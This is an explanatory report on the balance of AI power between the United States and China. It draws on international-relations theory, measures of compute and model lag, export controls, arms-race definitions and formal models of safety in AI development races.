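# The balance of power in AI and what research on international institutions says about managing it

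## Rival states, balance of power and international institutions

The balance of power in artificial intelligence (AI) is the distribution of AI capabilities among states. The phrase also refers to the tendency of states to act against any state that threatens to dominate the rest. The United States and China hold most of the capability, and many people fear that their competition will end in war or lead developers to neglect safety so they can keep up. One proposed remedy is an international institution, meaning a set of rules among states, with or without an organisation to run it. Anyone advising a government on such a proposal has to judge whether the rivals could agree to hold back and what would sustain the agreement.

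Political scientists were debating the balance of power and international institutions long before anyone proposed a treaty on AI. In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, Bode reviewed international relations research on AI and found that scholars who study its effect on the balance of power mostly rely on older concepts and see no pressing need for new ones. Some specialists in military innovation doubt that AI will change the balance as much as their colleagues assume.

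### The technology and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next.

Compute is the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Chips and data centres are physical, so exporters can withhold them and inspectors can count them much more easily than software or ideas.

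Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all tasks. Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used the word for AI in general, so an American official who speaks of superintelligence may mean ordinary systems.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, an AI model that finds software flaws for a company's engineers to repair can also find those flaws for an attacker.

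Private companies build nearly all frontier AI. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Other states matter largely through the supply chain, above all Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips are made, and the Netherlands, home of the firm that makes the machines for printing them. A government that signed an agreement on AI would therefore be promising restraint by firms it does not run. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI could in the long run move power from states to corporations and other private actors, but adds that Washington and Beijing still behave as great powers always have. The theories below treat each state as a single decision-maker, which is a larger simplification for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

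### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. A great power that breaks a treaty can expect complaints, and perhaps retaliation from states that are strong enough, but it doesn't face a court that can enforce the treaty the way courts enforce contracts between companies.

Realists explain world politics by competition for power and security. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, bases realism on five assumptions: states live under anarchy, with no authority above them; every state has some means of hurting the others; none can be certain of another's intentions; all want to survive; and all think strategically about how to do it. None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, but together they give each state reason to fear the rest, rely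 on itself and want more power than its rivals have. Other realists think states mostly want to preserve the balance they already have. Mearsheimer's assumptions also explain balancing, in which states arm or form alliances against whichever state looks likely to dominate.

States can threaten one another even when each wants only to keep what it has. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard account of why. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to become safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such harmless precautions available.

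Jervis described the choice with two games. In the Stag Hunt, everyone prefers to catch the stag together, but the hunt fails if one hunter leaves to chase a rabbit, so each will cooperate only if he trusts the others to. In the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a single round ends in mutual defection, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation. People who disagree about AI often differ on which game the United States and China are playing.

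Jervis argued that in either game, the strongest pressure to defect comes from the harm a state would suffer by cooperating with one that cheats. A state can wait for clear evidence of cheating only if it could survive being cheated; otherwise it has to act on suspicion. Inspection helps by giving warning, though even perfect inspection cannot show what the other side will want in ten years. Dividing a large bargain into small steps also helps, because neither side gains or loses much at any one step.

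The severity of the dilemma also depends on the weapons. Jervis asked whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. The two answers combine into four situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and a reason to strike first in a crisis | The dilemma remains, but states can often find policies that suit them all |
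| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

Europe's leaders before 1914 believed they were close to the worst case because they overestimated the advantage of attacking. Nuclear weapons have roughly the same effect as a strong defence, because an attacker expects to be destroyed in return. States have occasionally negotiated a better position. In 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which left each side better able to defend than to attack.

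Dual use seems to put AI in the upper row of the table. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its owner is training a medical assistant or a cyberweapon, so a rival learns little about intentions by watching it go up. It is far less clear which column AI belongs in. He and colleagues think that current military technology favours deterrence and defence, and that this makes a peaceful shift of power between the United States and China more likely than in earlier power shifts. They allow one exception, an offensive capability that works without fail and that a single power monopolises. They consider this unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread quickly, so their optimism depends on other powers being able to keep up with the leader in AI.

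### Why a shift in power can lead to war

The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. Because war is expensive, two governments that could foresee its outcome should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) complained that arguments from anarchy did not explain what prevents such a settlement.

In his argument, states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and whoever wins, fighting would do harm worth *a* to A and *b* to B. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Any division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* leaves both better off than fighting. If the odds are even and the harm to each side is a tenth of the stake, A and B should both accept any split from 40–60 to 60–40.

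Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach an agreement within that range. One is private information, because each government knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve and has a motive to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were confident that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance. The Japanese could not correct the Russian error without revealing how they planned to win.

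The other reason is the commitment problem. Both states would prefer a certain bargain to war, but one of them will later have a motive to break it, and no authority can hold it to its word. A shift in power creates this situation. Suppose state A is rising and state B is declining. B has an even chance of winning a war today but only a one-in-five chance from next year onwards. It values each year at nine-tenths of the year before, and a war would inflict losses on it equal to one year of the whole stake. If one year of the whole stake is worth 1, fighting now is worth 4 to B. Peace is worth at most 1.9, even if A hands over the entire stake this year, because from next year A will be strong enough to demand nine-tenths of it and B will have to give in. A would promise to ask for less, but B has no reason to believe the promise.

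In Fearon's general form, the declining state, B, attacks when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that the rising state, A, would win a war before and after the shift, and δ is the weight that the states give to the next period. B may attack even if it does not expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger.

Fearon's main historical case is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. Fearon argued that this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he did not claim that it caused the war alone. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further, arguing that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy,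 whom Fearon also cites, thought that preventive motives were rarely enough by themselves to cause a war.

The problem gets worse when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more. Compute is also a source of power, so a state that concedes chips to a rival strengthens that rival's position in later bargaining.

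*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to the development of superintelligence and concludes that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops it. The argument depends mostly on the commitment problem. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so, because no earlier promise would bind that state.

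This is a reason for alarm, but it also suggests what an agreement could do. Fearon noted that a rising state may gain by limiting the sources of its new strength, because doing so removes its rivals' motive to attack. Great powers once did something similar when a state that had won territory let its rivals take some as compensation. A verifiable cap on compute could serve the same purpose. Powell (2006) cautioned that the term "commitment problem" explains nothing if it means only that states live under anarchy. He traced Fearon's different versions of the problem to one mechanism, a large and rapid change in the distribution of power. For AI, then, an adviser can learn rather little about the danger of war from rivalry alone, and the size and speed of the expected shift in power matter more.

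### Whether institutions change anything

States write the rules of international institutions and then choose whether to obey them, since the institutions have no police force. Both sides of the academic dispute accept this, but they disagree about whether the rules change what states do.

Robert Keohane made the institutionalist case from realist premises in *After Hegemony* (1984). He assumed self-interested states under anarchy and argued that they should still cooperate more than realists expect, because fear of cheating often prevents cooperation and rules can reduce that fear. Robert Axelrod and Keohane developed the point in 1985. Institutions can provide information about what each party is doing, bring the same parties together repeatedly so that cheating puts future cooperation at risk, and link issues so that cheating on one agreement endangers the benefits of another.

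Cooperation depends largely on repeated interaction. In a standard example, two players each get 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. If the partner responds to any cheating by never cooperating again, the cheater gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation is then the better choice for any player who values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

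Mearsheimer answered that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have only marginal effects of their own. The strongest states create them to keep or increase their share of power. In his view NATO, the Western military alliance, helped to prevent a third world war, but it was an American tool for managing power, and the balance between the superpowers was the main reason war was avoided. He also observed that institutionalists had built their theory on trade and the environment, where a state that suffers from cheating can recover, but that a state cheated in military affairs may not get the chance to.

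Joseph Grieco had raised a further objection in 1988, arguing that even if nobody cheats, states worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals. A deal worth 3 to one side and 5 to the other makes both richer, but the side that gets 3 may still refuse because the other could turn the difference into military strength.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this fear blocks cooperation mainly when there are only two states, or very few. When there are many, a state that rejects good bargains for fear of helping its partner falls behind the states that accept them. His argument works well for world trade but much less well for AI, where two states matter far more than the rest. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, argued that institutions are useful even where relative gains matter, because they can show each party how the gains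 are divided. That argument seems to fit AI better, provided the parties can measure the gains.

The institutionalists have some historical support. Ruggie (1995) pointed out that American policymakers after 1945 pursued institutional aims in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists opposed them each time. This shows that the policymakers believed institutions would make a difference. It is harder to establish whether the institutions then kept the peace, because the balance of power throughout the period could also explain it.

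The most serious difficulty for AI is that repeated interaction, the remedy Axelrod and Keohane proposed, may not support cooperation. Fearon compared states under a large first-strike advantage to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game does not help them, because whoever wrongly trusts the other dies. The remedy would fail for the same reason if a secret dash to superintelligence brought a decisive strategic advantage. It could work if cheating brought only a modest lead, or one that took years to become useful. Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about how large and how immediate the advantage from cheating would be, even when people argue in terms of trust.

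The two schools are closer on arms control than their titles suggest. Jervis (1999), in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, argued that they disagree more about how much conflict is unnecessary than about how much conflict there is. Mearsheimer accepted that rivals can strike deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and satisfy concerns about cheating, citing the superpowers' arms control agreements as an example. An institutionalist would say that institutions exist to satisfy those concerns. On either view, an agreement on AI would have to let each side see what the other was doing and leave neither fearing that it had lost ground.

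The judgement therefore begins with measuring who is ahead in AI and by how much. The next steps are to identify the kind of race the rivals are in and then to study the precedents, including the failed plan for international control of atomic energy, the nuclear inspectorate that came later, and the wider record of treaties. It makes sense only after that to choose a form of institution, start with small measures such as hotlines, write limits that the other side can check, and ask how those limits could hold as the technology advances.

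## Measuring the balance of power in AI

If the danger of war depends on the size and speed of a shift in power, an adviser has to know who is ahead in AI and whether the gap is growing, but there is no agreed unit for measuring this. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposed treating AI somewhat like air power, by adding up a country's total compute and then counting its frontier models in the newest generation and in earlier ones. The paper gave no figures for particular countries, and its scheme covers what a country has more than how it uses it. In practice, analysts look at installed compute, the lag between the best models, control of the supply chain, adoption across the economy and military use. The United States leads by a wide margin in compute and a narrow one in models, while the other three are harder to score.

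### Installed compute

A country with more compute can train larger models, do more experiments and run more copies of a finished model. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American market leader Nvidia began shipping in 2022. They divide a chip's peak arithmetic speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips.

Epoch AI, a research group, works out where AI chips go from customs records, which is possible because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. In October 2026, its *Geopolitics of AI* reported that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was 78% for the first half of 2026 alone, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI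 chips by number, but its chips are weaker, so counting chips nearly doubles its apparent share of computing power.

Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries, and smugglers bring undeclared chips into China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to add up the compute from all these sources in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Where China's compute comes from | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
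|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with some 20 million worldwide. A second ChinaTalk writer independently reached nearly the same number by estimating what training and serving Chinese models requires, but ChinaTalk was confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude. The smuggling figure is especially uncertain; Epoch AI's own median estimate was 660,000, about a third of its total for China. The largest item is compute that China does not control, because the data centres' owners or the US government can cut off access.

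Single sites are easier to check. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* examined a campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They bought satellite images, identified the type and number of cooling units, and calculated how much heat the units could remove and so how much power the computers inside could draw. They left out one group of buildings because it had few cooling towers, though it looked almost the same as the others. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the rest. They estimated the campus's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents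 by early 2028.

This comparison is a poor guide to national totals, since Horinger held only about a tenth of the stock of Huawei's main AI chip. Compute figures also go out of date quickly. World capacity doubles every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so a total from a year ago is less than a third of today's. The H100-equivalent also measures only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, is slow at arithmetic but moves data quickly, and according to ChinaTalk it arguably beats the H100 at running finished models. Chips also need electricity, which *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) identifies as China's strong point.

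National totals also don't show who owns the compute. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government can regulate that compute, but it can't direct its use as it would direct a naval fleet.

### The lag between the best models

Compute is an input to AI development, so to compare results, analysts measure how long Chinese developers take to match a score that American developers have already reached. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

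Newer estimates of the lag are shorter. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The institute looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, but that category includes models from OpenAI as well as Chinese ones.

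All these figures are less exact than they look. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, V3.2, that scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, with an uncertainty range of 141.0 to 147.2. The bottom of that range matches the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, and the top is just above the score of o3, released that April. This one score is therefore consistent with a lag of seven and a half to ten months.

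The lag has larger problems than measurement error. It compares release dates, so it misses models that a laboratory has built but not released. Chinese developers can also narrow it by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which brings them close to the leader without giving them the means to go further. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation and talent can make up for scarce compute, and notes that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The same seven-month lag also means a larger difference in power between the two countries if models improve faster.

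### Supply-chain chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in production that a few suppliers control and that customers cannot quickly replace. The Dutch chip-printing machines and the Taiwanese factories are examples. The scarcest part for China is currently high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korean suppliers and feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

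China's own leverage comes from materials. It has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. This leverage seems to have helped China regain access to Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, recounted that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the renewed sales as made in exchange for China restarting shipments of critical materials.

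This indicator captures the power to change a rival's position, which chip counts do not measure. That power is easy to overrate, because carrying out a threat to restrict supply gives customers a strong reason to find substitutes, which reduces the supplier's leverage.

### Adoption and Ding's diffusion theory

The data on adoption are the poorest of all. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), so use alone doesn't distinguish between these countries. Revenue is a slightly more informative measure. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. But Chinese firms charge little and give many models away, so revenue probably understates how much people use Chinese models. The bank JPMorganChase counts Beijing's push to spread AI through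 the economy among China's main strengths.

If the political scientist Jeffrey Ding is right, adoption matters more than any other indicator. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), his study of the industrial revolutions, argues that the technologies that mattered most were general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which improve work in nearly every industry but take decades to do so. The country that spreads them most widely gains the most, even if it didn't invent them. This contradicts the usual account, in which a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its industries, with large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to make them work. In the 1980s, many Americans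 expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. It never did, which Ding attributes to American businesses putting computers to use more widely.

For AI, the theory predicts a long contest in which a few months' lead in models matters little. Ding expects the United States to do better than China because it trains competent AI engineers at many more universities and has closer ties between universities and companies. China has been better at inventing technology than at spreading it. The prediction would change if Beijing's current push to spread AI succeeded.

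The theory rests on Ding's evidence from earlier technologies, which could not improve themselves, so that evidence can't rule out a different outcome for AI. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), points out that if advanced models can speed up the development of their successors, the gap between leaders and followers could widen until the followers can never close it. Being first would then matter a great deal, and in the extreme case would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

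### Military use and Horowitz's adoption theory

Ding writes about economic power. The best-known theory for armed forces is Michael Horowitz's, which he set out in 2010 and applied to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argued that the effect of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational upheaval it takes to adopt. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favour rich, established powers, while those that require a force to reorganise can favour newcomers, because established forces have more to give up. For example, Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies learned to build a fleet around it.

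Horowitz saw AI as closer to the combustion engine than to a weapon. Because companies develop most of it for civilian customers, he expected it to spread quickly and give the first adopter only a short advantage. Purely military uses would be harder to copy and could give a longer one. By this theory, the United States has the money and the technology, but its commitment to carriers and crewed aircraft could slow it down. China has less invested in older ways of fighting and could gain by reorganising first, if its commanders are willing.

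Evidence on the military use of AI is thin so far. Segal reports that the American armed forces used Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Iran, even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic, one of the government's best suppliers, a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The United States therefore has wartime experience with AI. China has spent a decade on military-civil fusion, a policy of moving civilian technology quickly into the armed forces, and Segal considers its stable relations with companies an advantage. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, and outsiders can hardly tell how well its forces would use the technology they have. Military use is the indicator closest to what governments fear, but it is also the one they hide most carefully, and a report that an army uses a model is not evidence that the model helped.

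### Export controls as an attempt to shift the balance

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's progress in AI by restricting the chips it can buy. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell China chips that exceed set performance limits. The first limits covered both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower connections and almost the same arithmetic speed, and Chinese customers bought more than 230,000 of them before the United States extended the limits to cover them in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 and sold about 1.5 million by April 2025. Separate controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

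By late 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. CFR had warned that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That has not happened. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers and attributed it to their effort to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

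On 16 November the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. By ChinaTalk's numbers, such rentals are the largest gap in the controls, and ending all of them would reduce China's compute from about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million. The actual reduction will depend on enforcement, and the record on smuggling is not encouraging. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the discrepancy as a sign of smuggling.

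Critics say the export controls speed up the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and the company's money and engineers then help improve Huawei's products. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

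Despite this growth, Huawei's chips are weak enough that its 2026 output amounts to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Around half a million of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis also reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

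Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, over different periods. The controls have very probably deprived China of a great deal of compute and will continue to until about 2030. They have also given Chinese firms a protected market in which to learn. Nobody can yet say how much of that learning would have happened anyway, because China was building up its chip industry before the controls began.

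### Where other states stand

Segal describes the AI world as bipolar. By his count, American developers produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European developers three. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to secure a strong position in some part of the supply chain and to gain from using AI even if they do not build the best models. Ding's theory would support the second hope. These economies' share of compute will probably stay small. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 5% for Europe in 2031, 15% for China and 11% for all other countries outside the United States.

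Some of these states do have a chokepoint, but working out which state holds it takes care. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, mapped the positions of 47 countries and found that the result depends on whether one counts by company headquarters or by factory location. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. They caution that neither kind of link gives a government control by itself.

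Most states will also have to choose a supplier, and their options are narrowing. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. That leaves most buyers dependent on American chips for now. American analysts want to turn this dependence into an alliance. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, think democracies have a limited time to pull ahead together, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's scale of production and demand without partners. If they are right, the middle powers matter more to the balance than their own compute suggests, because the American position partly depends on them.

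### When two indicators disagree

Whether China was catching up in 2026 depends on the measure. The AI Security Institute found that China's lag fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven, but Epoch found that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of the year, above its 72% average since 2022.

The lag and the compute share can both be accurate. The lag shows how quickly Chinese developers can reproduce what others have shown to be possible, which takes far less compute than finding it first. The compute share shows how much research each country can do next and how many copies of a model it can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) drew this distinction and recommended that American policymakers worry less about model scores. It also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but they did not on Epoch's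 index.

When each government relies on the indicator that frightens it, both can believe they are the declining power. American officials who track how far Chinese models lag behind see their lead disappearing, while Chinese officials who track compute see a gap that will soon be too wide to close. In Fearon's account, the declining power has a motive to strike early. If the two governments agreed on a measure, at most one of them could believe it was declining.

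The risk is no lower if each government relies on the indicator that makes it look strongest. Suppose each believes it has a 70% chance of winning a war and would lose a tenth of the stake's value by fighting. Each will then refuse any settlement that gives it less than 60% of the stake, and no settlement can give both that much. Better data would help, but the existing data leave room for either mistake. ChinaTalk's range for China's compute is so wide that one government could believe the low end and the other the high end, and neither could prove the other wrong.

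## Deciding what kind of race it is

Politicians and journalists usually call the competition between the United States and China an AI race or an AI arms race. The right remedy depends on what kind of race it is. Rivals who would both prefer to slow down mainly need to reassure each other, whereas rivals who each want to win will keep an agreement only if they would lose something by cheating.

### Whether it is an arms race

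Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that there was no AI arms race. He used political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more comparable states at the same time, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. By Wallace's figures, defence budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10%, and sometimes as much as 25%, in an arms race. The United States and China arguably meet the criteria of rivalry and comparable strength, but the American armed forces spent only about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of the defence budget. Like Horowitz, Scharre did not regard AI as a weapon, and he added that nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships.

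The spending figures have changed since then. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that runs them. The group received $225.9 million the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the current budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Both proposed increases are far above Wallace's threshold.

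Congress has not agreed to them, though. Most of the money for autonomy depended on a separate budget bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a draft that gives the group an additional $3 billion. The draft's total is nearly $1.1 trillion, not much more than this year's budget. Even $3 billion would be 13 times what the group received last year. Wallace's test also requires a second state that is spending for the same reason, and China's published defence budget is not detailed enough to show whether China is doing so. One of the generals who presented the American request justified it by pointing to drone warfare in Ukraine.

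So AI as a whole still fails the test, but military AI may pass it before long. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that arms-race dynamics in military AI are already observable. In their account, smaller wars serve as testing grounds, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share what they learn there. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, by Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, also treats such races as real. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race* places AI development between an arms race and an innovation race, driven by a mix of security, prosperity and national status. It also finds that states have chances to cooperate but rarely take them.

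Scharre thought the competition was dangerous even though it was not an arms race. He described a security dilemma in speed, in which each side hands more decisions to machines because the other side's machines react faster, until neither side's commanders can control a battle. He also worried that armed forces would skip tests in order to field AI first. They have skipped tests under much weaker pressure. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, were behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no rival was about to field a better aircraft.

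### Reassurance or enforcement

Jervis's two games, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, can differ by a single number. Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race, with these payoffs for the state that is choosing:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds 2/3. In this game, a Stag Hunt, a state that is only 50% confident that its rival will show restraint will race.

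If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. That is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The first game calls for reassurance. If visible restraint or an inspection raises a state's confidence from 50% to 70%, the state changes its policy without being threatened. Reassurance does nothing in the second game, where the agreement has to make cheating less attractive. Suppose inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a secret racer early enough for the rival to join the race, leaving the cheater with 2 instead of 5. The expected payoff from cheating is then 5 − 3*q*, which falls below the 4 from joint restraint once *q* exceeds one third. Inspectors could therefore miss most cheating and still deter it. But the states would now be in a Stag Hunt, so each would still have to trust that the other was restraining.

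The inspectors' job gets much harder as the payoff from racing alone rises. If that payoff were 20, they would have to catch about 89% of cheaters in time. An adviser therefore needs to know how much each government thinks it would gain by racing alone, and each government has to guess what the other thinks. An American president who would happily hold back if China did will still race if he believes that China's payoffs are those of the second game.

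### What the formal models found about safety

These payoffs leave out how careful the racers are. Several theorists modeled that choice before 2025, when powerful AI seemed further away. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* stands for enmity, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

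Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. Against this, it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is

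1 − *µ*/(*en*),

or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. It becomes safer when skill matters more than corner-cutting, which is what a high *µ* means.

The result changes when every team can see every other team's capability. The leader then cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. Its safety level is *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is the size of the lead and *e* is the enmity between teams. In this model, a close race is therefore very dangerous if both sides know that it is close. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.5 runs a 50% risk of disaster, and one with a lead of 0.1 runs a 90% risk.

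Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

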